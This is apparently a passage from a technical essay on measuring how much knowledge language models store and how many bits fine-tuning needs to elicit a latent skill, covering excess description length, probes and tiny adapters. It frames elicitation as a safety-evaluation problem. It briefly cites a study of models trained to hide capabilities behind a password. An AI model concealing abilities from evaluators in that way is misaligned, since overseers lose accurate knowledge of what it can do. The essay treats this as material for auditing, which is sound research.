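Another way to measure how much a network stores is to see how coarsely one can round its weights before its predictions get worse. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this to the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how quickly the region of nearby weight settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the tolerated increase in loss gets smaller. A low λ means that many changes to the weights make little difference, so the weights can be less precise. Their theory says that a network with d weights and a tolerated increase of ε needs roughly

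(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε) bits per weight.

They tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many stages of training. For models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, they rounded the weights increasingly coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Over much of training, the precision a model needed rose linearly with its estimated λ (R² = 0.98, excluding some saved copies). The λ estimates depend on the estimation procedure's settings and probably differ from the true values.

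This method works on real models and needs no invented facts. But it gives one number for everything in the network, from grammar to birthdays, so it can't show whether the network contains a particular fact.

### Knowledge as ranking

*Inside-Out* measures knowledge of individual facts by how well a model ranks possible answers, not by counting bits. For each question, it pairs every correct answer with every wrong one. The knowledge score K is the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher, and knowledge is perfect when K = 1.

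The study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model, and another model marked them right or wrong. If the correct answer on file was not among them, the researchers added it. They then compared four scoring methods, three of which used only output probabilities: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "correct" when asked to check the answer. The fourth was a linear probe on the model's activations.

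The probe had the highest K for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best output-based score, but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking the model to check an answer always scored highest among the output-based methods, so a model may recognise answers that it is unlikely to produce.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. Volvo Buses makes this bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The answer's probability ranked three pairs correctly, the model's own check ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

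However, a perfect ranking need not give a short code. The probe gave the two correct answers probabilities of only 0.47 and 0.08 of being correct. Encoding which of the six candidates were correct would take about 4.9 bits with the probe's probabilities, compared with 6 bits under the uniform code. Poor calibration of this kind lengthens the code but does not affect K.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it.

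Turning this knowledge into better answers was harder. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy with the probe would have reached 32.0%. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained only one percentage point from the probe's choices, while Llama, with the smallest gap, gained 3.3 points.

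### Does the scorer bring its own knowledge?

The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, so it could have picked up knowledge the model lacks. It is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because the researchers removed training questions that overlapped with the test. They also trained it on questions the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one to the same question. This encouraged the probe to learn which answer was right, not just which questions were easy for the model.

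The training examples were biased because the correct answers were the model's default answers, while the wrong ones were sampled much more randomly. The probe may therefore have learned to prefer answers to which the model assigns high probability. But that preference would have lowered the scores of correct answers that never appeared in 1,000 attempts, so it can't explain why the probe ranked some of them first. Luck is also a poor explanation, at least for the questions about spouses, which had more than 200 distinct candidates each on average.

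A more serious concern is that the probe may have learned from its training labels what correct answers usually look like, such as which record labels are common or how specific a company name should be. The output-based methods had no such training. *Inside-Out* defines hidden knowledge as an advantage over every possible function of the output, but it tests only three, all untrained. A fairer comparison would train one classifier on the output probabilities and another on the text alone, using the same 2,000 questions. Until then, the 40% is best read as the advantage of a trained internal scorer over untrained external ones, and part of that advantage may come from the training.

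*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) avoids a trained scorer by giving the model the first token of the correct answer and checking whether the model can produce the rest. As a control, the paper also gives the model the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type and similar probability, because a hint might help any guess.

### Whether storage predicts answers

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the facts a model stored were a good predictor of the questions it could answer. After further training on questions and answers, the models could state everything they had learned about the imaginary people. But they had seen each fact many times, usually in varied wording, and few real facts are repeated that way.

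At the other extreme, Morris and colleagues found that some models could not reproduce any of their training passages, although a simple test based on loss could tell those passages from new ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 out of 1. A model can therefore store enough about a text for a test to identify it as training data, but too little to reproduce it.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same mismatch in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if, in at least one of two tests, the model can supply it after reading the original passage up to that point. It counts a fact as known if the model can answer all four questions about it, two of which ask for the fact in reverse. Leading models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% without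 reasoning first. With reasoning, they failed to recall 11% or 12%.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because passing at least one of two tests is easier than passing four out of four. A model that passed each test with an independent probability of 0.8 would encode 96% of the facts and know 41%. Comparing question directions gives better evidence that models fail to recall facts they have encoded. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. Reversed questions were no harder when models could choose from a list of answers, so the association was available in both directions, but the models had more trouble producing the answer when the order was reversed.

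Increasing model size improved storage more than recall. From the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to the largest (27 billion), the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while the share that a model encoded but could not recall grew to as much as 40% without reasoning.

The number of bits a model can store per parameter limits how many unrelated facts it can state from memory. Below that limit, the number is a poor guide to what the model will say, and it doesn't show whether those statements are true, since a false birth date takes as many bits to store as a real one.

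## Bits learned in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can improve a model's answers either by eliciting a skill it already had or by teaching it a new one. Donoway and colleagues think the difference matters for safety, because someone with little data and computing power could elicit a dangerous skill the model already has, while teaching a missing skill takes more information. They propose counting the bits a model learns from its training labels, and they expect eliciting a skill to take few bits and teaching one to take many.

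### Excess description length

Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L_test,

where ℓᵢ is the code length of the i-th training label under the model as it stood just before training on that label, and n is the number of labels. The sum is therefore the prequential code length. L_test is the average code length of a new label under the finished model. Subtracting n × L_test removes the bits that the finished model would still need for an equally large set of new labels, and what remains is the information that the model absorbed.

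An ordinary training run provides both terms of EDL. The sum adds up the losses recorded during the first pass through the data, and the test loss is measured on held-out examples. Developers often train on the same data several times, but later passes add nothing to the sum, because the receiver in the communication game already has the labels and can repeat the training without receiving anything more. Later passes can still lower the test loss, which raises EDL.

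In the example with 1,000 yes/no labels, the probes on representations A and B both finished with a loss of 0.2 bits per label, so encoding 1,000 new labels would take 200 bits with either probe. EDL is 330 − 200 = 130 bits for A and 430 − 200 = 230 bits for B. If further passes reduced A's loss on new labels to 0.15 bits per label, its EDL would rise to 180 bits.

On a graph of loss against the number of labels seen, EDL is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at the final test loss. Dividing EDL by n gives the average loss during the first pass minus the final loss. For A, this difference is 0.13 bits, although A's loss fell by 0.8 bits, from 1 to 0.2. A learner that reaches its final loss almost immediately has an EDL close to zero, however much it improved. A small EDL with a large improvement is the expected sign of elicitation.

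The values 130 and 230 match the surplus description lengths of the same probes only because the tolerance chosen there equals the final loss. Donoway and colleagues define the surplus against the lowest loss any model of the same kind could reach. EDL can't exceed that surplus, and the difference per label shrinks to zero if training approaches the best possible model as the dataset grows.

### What affects the measurement

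A model can't absorb a negative amount of information, so a measure of what it absorbs should not go below zero. Donoway and colleagues prove that expected EDL is never negative if the training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution and no training step raises the loss on that distribution in expectation. They call training that meets the second condition population-monotonic. A small enough learning rate or stopping before the model overfits can ensure this.

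The proof relies on each label being new to the model when the sender encodes it. The label's expected code length therefore equals the model's loss on the whole distribution at that moment. If that loss never rises, every term in the sum is at least as large as the final loss, so the difference can't be negative.

Overfitting breaks the guarantee. If the probe on A trained for so long that encoding each new label took 0.5 bits, its EDL would be 330 − 500 = −170 bits. A distribution shift between training and test data can have the same effect. Even in a well-run experiment, one measurement is only an estimate, because the total depends on which examples the researchers drew and in what order. With a large enough test set, the relative uncertainty of EDL per label shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so measurements are noisiest on the smallest datasets, where elicitation should be easiest to see.

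Like the prequential code length, EDL depends on the training algorithm. Two runs with different learning rates may finish with the same test loss, but the slower one encodes more labels while its predictions are still poor. If it needs ten times as many examples to reach each level of loss, its EDL is about ten times as large. A badly chosen learning rate could make a latent skill look like a new one. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence desirable because training procedures differ in how efficiently they use data, but they advise using the same algorithm in any comparison.

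Batch size matters for a similar reason. Most software updates a model after a batch of examples, so the sender encodes every label in a batch before the model learns from any of them. Suppose one yes/no example is enough to show a model which of two answer conventions to follow. Encoding the first batch takes one bit if it contains one example but 64 bits if it contains 64, even though the model needed only one of them. Researchers can measure an EDL of a few bits only if the first batch is very small.

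### Random labels and single examples

Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to show what EDL measures. In the simplest, every label is an independent random choice among k options. Learning one label doesn't help the model predict another, so training labels and new labels both take log₂ k bits each, and the expected EDL is zero. A network could still memorise 1,000 coin-toss labels over many passes. EDL excludes this memorisation, but the measure that Yang and colleagues use would be about 1,000 bits, because it subtracts only the bits the trained network needs to encode the training labels themselves.

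The result assumes that the model initially assigns equal probability to each option. The pretrained models in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* assigned higher probability to ordinary language, so random token sequences at first took more bits to encode than they contained. If training corrects such a bias, new random sequences also take fewer bits to encode. EDL would count at least part of that saving, although the sequences have no pattern to learn beyond their randomness.

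Another toy model starts with a language model that can add. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", it is equally likely to give the number, a description such as "a simple addition problem", or an equivalent expression such as "2 × 2". One training example with the answer "4" is enough to show which kind of reply to give. That answer takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits to encode, and later answers take none. After 1,000 examples, EDL is still 1.58 bits, but each new answer takes 1.58 fewer bits to encode than it would have before training. A few bits learned in training can produce a large gain because the model uses them on every question.

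A yes/no label adds at most one bit to EDL on average, even if it can eliminate many rules. Suppose there are eight equally likely rules, so identifying the right one takes three bits. If the rules split evenly on each question, each label takes one bit to encode and eliminates half of the remaining rules, so the model needs three labels. One label can identify the right rule only if no other rule predicts that label. Such a label takes three bits to encode, but it occurs only one time in eight. The rest of the time, the opposite label takes 0.19 bits and eliminates one rule, so the average is 0.54 bits.

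If the model's initial probabilities are realistic, a label adds on average at most its own entropy to EDL, which for a yes/no label is at most one bit. Donoway and colleagues derive this limit for evenly split rules in their appendix, but a passage in their main text suggests that a label with little entropy can convey more information about the rule than its entropy. This is impossible, because the mutual information between two variables can't exceed the entropy of either. Longer answers have more entropy, so one written solution can convey far more information than one yes/no label.

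### Rare inputs, many concepts and format

Learning a rule that saves one bit on 1% of inputs lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits. Fine-tuning on mostly ordinary questions could therefore teach a dangerous skill that is rarely needed and still show a low EDL per example. Measuring EDL separately on the inputs that call for the skill would avoid this problem.

Teaching should look different when a task has many parts that the model has to learn one by one. In this toy model there are K concepts, and each example involves one of them, chosen at random. An example of an unfamiliar concept takes Δ bits more to encode than an example of a familiar one, and one exposure makes a concept familiar. After n examples, about K(1 − e^(−n/K)) concepts are familiar, and the first pass has cost Δ extra bits for each. A new example still involves an unfamiliar concept with probability e^(−n/K). Subtracting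 that remaining cost gives

EDL ≈ Δ × [K(1 − e^(−n/K)) − n e^(−n/K)].

The table applies this to 100 concepts with Δ = 1 bit. The last column assumes the answers also follow an unfamiliar format, which takes the model a total of 20 bits to learn from the first few examples.

| Examples | EDL (bits) | EDL per example | EDL per example, including format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.05 |
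| 100 | 26 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 179 | 53 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 500 | 96 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Without the format, EDL per example rises until about 179 examples, when the model has seen about 83 of the 100 concepts, and then falls. It rises at first because each new example adds to what the model can predict, while most new questions still involve concepts it hasn't seen. In the arithmetic example, where one reply was enough to establish the rule, EDL per example is 1.58/n and falls from the start. Donoway and colleagues propose using this difference to distinguish elicitation, where EDL per example falls steadily, from teaching, where it first rises.

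The table also shows two ways to get the wrong answer. Researchers who started measuring at 500 examples would see only the fall and might conclude that the model already knew the concepts. Learning a format can also hide the rise completely. In this example, the rise disappears if the format takes more than about 10 bits to learn, which is only two unexpected tokens at about five bits each.

Donoway and colleagues warn about the effect of format and recommend scoring only the answer tokens or teaching the format beforehand. Scoring only the answer tokens may not be enough, because if a model is likely to begin with "The" and the right answer is the bare letter B, the answer token's score still includes the bits needed to learn the format.

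### The experiments

Elizabeth Donoway tested the predictions for a companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026). She used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily for elicitation but rose at first for teaching. Elicitation also took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large share of a model's best performance. This fits *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), where training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning.

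As a control, Donoway shuffled the labels, and EDL fell to nearly zero. This result supports the claim that EDL measures learnable structure rather than the amount of training. The control doesn't help distinguish elicitation from teaching, because shuffling destroys the structure in both cases.

The best evidence comes from an intervention in which Donoway gave a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, before measuring EDL on the target task. This turned a teaching task into an elicitation task. EDL per token fell with more data instead of rising, and the model needed about 10 to 100 times less information. Donoway had supplied the prior knowledge and so did not need to infer it from the bit counts.

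The experiments also compared full fine-tuning with training only a LoRA adapter. Adapters did clearly worse once EDL exceeded a certain number of bits per trainable parameter. This threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 for eliciting a latent skill and over 1 for teaching a new one. An adapter with 100,000 parameters would therefore reach its limit at about 1,000 to 10,000 bits for a latent skill and over 100,000 bits for a new one.

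The elicitation threshold can't be a limit on storage, because *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* measured a capacity of 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter for adapters on a small language model, at least 20 times the threshold. Donoway and colleagues suggest the threshold is low because the data contain little that the model still has to learn, but they say the theoretical basis for both thresholds is unknown.

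The teaching threshold is closer to real storage limits, but those limits depend on where the adapter sits in the network. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, adapters in the layers that process each token separately stored 2.27 bits per parameter, compared with 0.53 for adapters of similar size in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. An adapter's capacity is also not evidence of what the underlying model knows. Once training could adjust the scale of the model's outputs, an adapter on a network with random weights stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than the 2.96 stored by one on a pretrained network.

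### From few bits to prior knowledge

The intervention shows that prior knowledge reduces the number of bits a model has to learn. A safety tester, however, has to infer prior knowledge from a small number of bits, and the small number could have other explanations.

An independent study supports the general idea that models learn facts faster when they already partly know them. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their catalogue codes, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted a fact as latent if at least one answer was right. The model learned latent facts after an average of 2.9 passes through the data and the others after 11.4. Facts it had answered correctly in at least a tenth of the samples took one pass.

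After 20 passes, the model had learned 98.4% of the latent facts, but also 69.7% of the others. Eventually learning a fact is therefore weak evidence that the model already knew it, and learning it quickly is better evidence. Speed could also reflect other properties of the facts, such as how often a code appears in medical articles, but latent knowledge remained a strong predictor after Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi adjusted for three measures of popularity.

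The study also shows how EDL can fail to detect teaching. Catalogue codes are largely arbitrary, so learning one is little help in predicting another. In a second experiment on terms from genetics, the researchers trained the model on 400 codes and tested it on unseen codes that it initially got wrong. It got only 5.8% of these right at any point during training. An EDL measured on unseen terms would therefore be small even if the model had learned hundreds of new facts. A low EDL suggests elicitation only if performance on new examples has improved a lot.

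Easy tasks are another problem. Suppose a model must learn to answer "yes" whenever a sentence has an even number of words, and it initially assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules, including this one. Ten bits are enough to single it out. The model could be described as already containing the rule as a possibility, which is how Donoway and colleagues describe elicitation in their toy model. The same description would cover any rule the network can learn, with more bits needed for less probable rules. The number of bits then measures how improbable the rule was under the initial model, and there is no obvious point at which selecting a rule becomes learning one.

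Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a different boundary. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice within a limited number of attempts. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creates one if it extends the set. Code length gives a rough estimate of how many attempts a behaviour takes. An answer that takes 10 bits to encode appears about once in 1,000 samples, while one that takes 30 bits appears about once in a billion. Li and Liu don't specify how many attempts to allow, and the boundary depends on that choice.

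The accessible-support criterion and EDL can disagree. A model might never answer true/false questions with the invented words "zum" and "dax", so that behaviour is outside its accessible support. A handful of examples could still teach it the convention in a few dozen bits. On ordinary yes/no questions, even a model that guesses at random will produce the right answer within a few samples. Sampling is more informative when answers are long or have many alternatives, as with the catalogue codes.

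Li and Liu count much format control and instruction following as elicitation, which is reasonable because a pretrained model can often already write in the required form. But if fine-tuning raises a score on science questions mainly by getting the model to answer with a single letter, the low EDL shows that the format was easy to learn. Showing that the model knows the science takes separate evidence, such as its accuracy before fine-tuning, measured by comparing only the probabilities of the permitted letters.

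Comparisons between models are also risky. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters, compressed them, and recorded the smallest version that kept at least 90% of the gain from training. Keeping the gain in mathematics took 0.41 bits per adapter value on Qwen2.5-7B but 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model specialised in mathematics. Fewer bits therefore don't always mean more prior knowledge, since the specialised model is the better of the two at mathematics. It may have had less left to improve, and preserving those improvements may have taken more precise changes. The ranking of datasets also varied between models. Tagging financial data needed the fewest bits on six of the seven models, but mathematics needed fewer on Qwen2.5-7B.

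Compressed adapter size and EDL are different quantities, so these results don't refute the patterns in *Bits That Count*. But they do suggest that one should check a threshold before applying it to a different model.

EDL measures improvement in prediction, which may come from understanding, memorised patterns or a statistical shortcut. Donoway and colleagues say that it doesn't measure knowledge in any philosophical sense. EDL can also be low because the model already showed its full ability before fine-tuning, leaving nothing latent to elicit.

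Researchers could test the inference directly on models whose capabilities are known. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models with hidden capabilities that a password reveals. Researchers could measure EDL while fine-tuning such a model without its password, and again while fine-tuning a copy that never had the skill. They could also measure EDL for an easy rule that neither model knew. If learning that rule took as few bits as recovering the hidden skill, a low EDL alone would not show that a capability existed before fine-tuning.

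### The need for trusted labels

All of this assumes the labels are right. Donoway and colleagues state that the test set must accurately reflect the true distribution the model is trained to predict. For arithmetic or science exams, researchers can meet this condition by checking the answers. EDL therefore suits tests for hidden skills that experts can grade, including many dangerous skills.

People can't supply labels known to be true for questions they can't settle. In an invented example, people label 1,000 statements for training and another 1,000 for testing, and a shared misconception makes them wrong about 100 in each set. A model that always gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 needs about 0.47 bits to encode each label. If fine-tuning teaches it to predict people's labels perfectly, its test loss falls to zero, and EDL equals the total code length of the first pass. By this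 measure the model has absorbed useful information, even though its answers have become less true.

A model trained on human writing probably already represents popular beliefs, so a few examples might be enough to make it report them. Fine-tuning would then produce a low EDL and a large improvement in the test score, which is the pattern expected of elicitation. In a sense it would have elicited the model's knowledge, but that is knowledge of what people believe. Correct test labels would reveal the mistake, because the fine-tuned model would be confidently wrong on a tenth of them.

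People could instead measure EDL only on questions they can answer reliably. A direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers to those questions, so the test loss after training can't distinguish them. A difference in EDL would show which was easier to learn, and that might be the human simulator.

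## The shortest program or update that surfaces a skill

Excess description length counts the bits a model absorbs from training data. Another way to look for a latent skill is to count the bits that must be added to a trained model before it performs a task well. If a short prompt is enough, most of what the task requires was already in the model.

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues turned a pre-trained model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. Other researchers supported the idea by changing very few parameters or only the prompt. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes the usual counterargument, that post-training teaches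 specific skills, since some models kept improving with up to 14.3 million fine-tuning examples. The two sides had no shared definition of "knowledge" or "superficial", so Vergara-Browne and colleagues restated the hypothesis in terms of program length.

### Task complexity

A task T consists of possible inputs, a probability for each, and a rule for scoring answers. In school mathematics, for example, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program's score is its average over the inputs. For a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the definitions are

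C(T_δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ,

C(T_δ | θ) = the same length when the program can also read θ,

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

The task complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task without the model. The information I that the model contains about the task at that score is the task complexity minus the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score using the model. If 90% accuracy took a program of 800 million bits without the model and 8,000 bits with it, the model would contain nearly all the necessary information. Kolmogorov complexity is the special case of task complexity in which the only task is to print one string exactly.

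The value of I is never negative, because a program can ignore the weights. It also can't exceed the length of the shortest description of the weights by more than a small constant, because a program without access to the model could include that description. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks with a high C(T_δ) have a low C(T_δ | θ) for a pre-trained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cut-off for "low", so they plot the best score they can reach at each program length.

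The experiments measure only C(T_δ | θ). Estimating C(T_δ) would mean finding the shortest program that solves school mathematics without a pre-trained model, and nobody knows how to do that. The experiments therefore show how little one has to add to a model, but not how many bits the model contributes.

### Prompts, data and adapters as programs

The definition puts the three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis on one scale, because each corresponds to a type of program. All the programs are Python scripts that load the model, adapt it and answer the test questions, but they differ in what comes with the script.

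| Type | What comes with the script | Size of that material | Size of the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task | Code length of the text under the model | 3,704 bits |
| Training data | Examples for fine-tuning | Code length of each batch under the model as trained so far | 2,832 bits |
| Adapter | The weights of a LoRA adapter | 16 bits per weight, or fewer if training also learns the precision | 8,376 bits |

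The data program uses a prequential code, so by the end it has a fine-tuned model, although it never contained any weights.

Like other measured code lengths, the length of a program that reaches the target score is only an upper bound, and some of these bounds are loose. An ordinary zip program shrank the models' weight files by about a fifth, but the researchers left this step out because it took up to two hours each time. They also tried combining the data and adapter methods, but this produced no shorter programs. Their curve may be close to the best possible, or this combination may have been a poor one.

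The count leaves out all library code, including the large packages that run language models. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the choice of language and libraries can matter a lot when a program is only about 4,000 bits long, and somebody could cheat by moving an entire solution into a library. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this. The most specialised library they used compresses text with a language model and contains nothing about mathematics or French. Leaving out library code makes the absolute lengths hard to interpret, but it affects comparisons between two models less when both use the same libraries.

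### How short the programs were

The experiments used three open models: SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo3 with 7 billion and 32 billion. The tasks were school mathematics (the GSM8K benchmark), translation from English to French, and following instructions that a computer can check, such as "use only lowercase".

Without adaptation, the pre-trained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. At least 2,832 of those bits are the script, so the examples took up no more than about 1,500 bits. A program of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) raised the score only to 78.4%, and much longer programs did not improve on that substantially. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with reference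 translations. In instruction following, the models needed slightly over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) to reach their best scores.

In general, prompts made the best short programs, training data the best medium ones and adapters the best long ones. This explains part of the earlier disagreement. Critics had correctly observed that a few examples don't bring a model to its best score, but they can still account for most of the improvement, while the last few points require hundreds of times as many bits.

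### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Olmo3-7B's best score in mathematics was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% with pre-trained weights, the latter using a program of about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes). For pre-trained SmolLM3, the mathematics score levelled off only at 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes). After post-training, programs a tiny fraction as long could match the pre-trained model's best performance, and going beyond about 10,000 bits (roughly a kilobyte) hardly improved any score.

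The 6.2-gigabyte figure is probably a large overestimate. It is about the size of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, so the program must have contained the entire fine-tuned model. The researchers put the compressed mathematics dataset at only 30 million bits, so a program that contained the dataset and repeated the same training exactly would produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long. The contrast between megabytes and a kilobyte is better supported.

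The result for random weights is also only a bound. A program containing a copy of the fine-tuned Olmo3-7B would score 67.6% whatever weights it was given, and it would be no longer than the full-model programs in the study. The search did not find this program because it only covered training the random weights on the task's own data.

The comparison between checkpoints suggests that, at least up to a certain score, post-training changes a model's access to its knowledge more than the knowledge itself. If 0.6 megabytes are enough to bring the pre-trained Olmo3-7B to 67.6%, its weights lacked at most 0.6 megabytes of the information needed for that score, compared with the 23.7 terabytes of data used in pretraining. But 0.6 megabytes is about the length of a 100,000-word book, so it could still include some new knowledge.

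The evidence does not extend above that score. Post-training raised SmolLM3's best result in mathematics from 58.4% to 82.8%, and no program in the study brought the pre-trained checkpoint close to the higher figure. Post-training may have added content there. Its 150 gigabytes of data included synthetic questions based on the benchmark's training problems and examples built on the rules of the instruction-following test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the collapse in program length, and they added translation and a test of logical inference to separate the two effects. The pre-trained checkpoints also seem to come from the end of the first training stage. If so, the comparison includes a middle stage, which for SmolLM3 covered another 3.2 trillion tokens.

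A short program therefore shows that a model can easily be made to produce answers that the scorer counts as good. If the scorer went by popular belief, a short instruction to answer as most people would might get an excellent score.

### A few random parameters

An alternative to measuring a whole program is to fine-tune only a few of a model's parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* chose those parameters at random. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained and fully fine-tuned model, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered followed a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. This pattern held across task types, model sizes and model families, and in models trained to reason at length.

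At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits and 10,000 hold 20 kilobytes. Recording which parameters changed adds almost nothing to the size, because a short random seed reproduces the choice. These sizes are close to the lengths of the shortest programs for Olmo3, although the methods have little in common. They are also upper bounds, since fewer parameters might be enough if they were chosen better.

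The random choice makes the result more striking because nobody picked parameters already known to matter for the task. But as with a low excess description length, much of the gain may come from learning the answer format rather than from better reasoning.

### Thirteen parameters

The most extreme result of this kind comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for an eight-billion-parameter model has about three million parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

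W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W and represent its strongest directions. The matrices P are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which all layers can share, so the whole update can be as small as one number.

Reinforcement learning on 7,500 school mathematics problems raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters, which take up 208 bits (26 bytes). The model wrote four solutions to each problem, and the training favoured those with the right final answer. With 120 parameters, accuracy reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions, reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

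Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what a model has to encode under each method. Imitating a written solution makes the model learn all of its details, including many, such as its wording, that have nothing to do with getting the answer right. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but that bit is relevant. The size of the smallest successful update therefore depends on the training method as well as the model. An auditor who tried only supervised fine-tuning would have concluded that the skill was much harder to bring out.

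They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, perhaps towards longer solutions. Their own results give reason to wonder how much had to change at all. In a second experiment, with harder training problems, the same model scores 88.2% on the school problems before training, instead of 76%. Training 13 parameters raises the score to 91.8%, a gain of less than four points instead of 15.

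### The October follow-up

*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) retested tiny adapters in 2,098 training runs on ten models. It compared reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimisation, which tries values for the adapter's parameters, scores each attempt on a batch of problems, and uses a statistical model to choose the next values. With one to four parameters, Bayesian optimisation matched or beat reinforcement learning on most models, using about 30% of the computation.

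Their measurements of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are more relevant here. The table shows them beside the results of the second experiment by Morris and colleagues, all as percentages of problems solved.

| Benchmark | Morris: untrained | Morris: 13 parameters | Kulkarni: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 75.4 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 41.2 |
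| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 36.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 13.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 50.0 |

On most of these benchmarks, the untrained model in one study does about as well as the trained model in the other. Morris and colleagues took their untrained scores from earlier work by others, so differences in prompts or grading software could account for part of the apparent gain. The two studies also used different limits on answer length, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The table doesn't establish the cause. A fair test would have to score the model before and after training with the same setup. Kulkarni and colleagues did this and found almost no improvement in this model, which they describe as having "no gain to find", with up to four parameters.

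The result also varies by model family. With up to four parameters, reinforcement learning changed the scores of the base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and DeepSeek by at most 1.9 points on the first two benchmarks in the table. Morris and colleagues had already found that Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance. They mention evidence that Qwen saw similar problems in pretraining. If so, the skill would still be latent, but it would be more a memory of familiar problems than a general ability to reason. The Llama result could equally mean that the model lacks the skill or that the few directions TinyLoRA can adjust don't bring it out.

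The base version of Qwen2.5-7B did improve. Before training, it solved 88.0% of the school problems when it always chose the likeliest next token, but only 64.9% when it sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities. Training four parameters raised accuracy with random sampling by 6.9 points using reinforcement learning and 9.8 using Bayesian optimisation, but neither method made much difference when the model always chose the likeliest token. This suggests that the model's likeliest answers were already usually right, and that training mostly made it produce them more consistently. In a smaller Qwen model, training two parameters raised accuracy by 27 points, partly by stopping the model from repeating itself until it ran out of space.

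### Bits spent on the search

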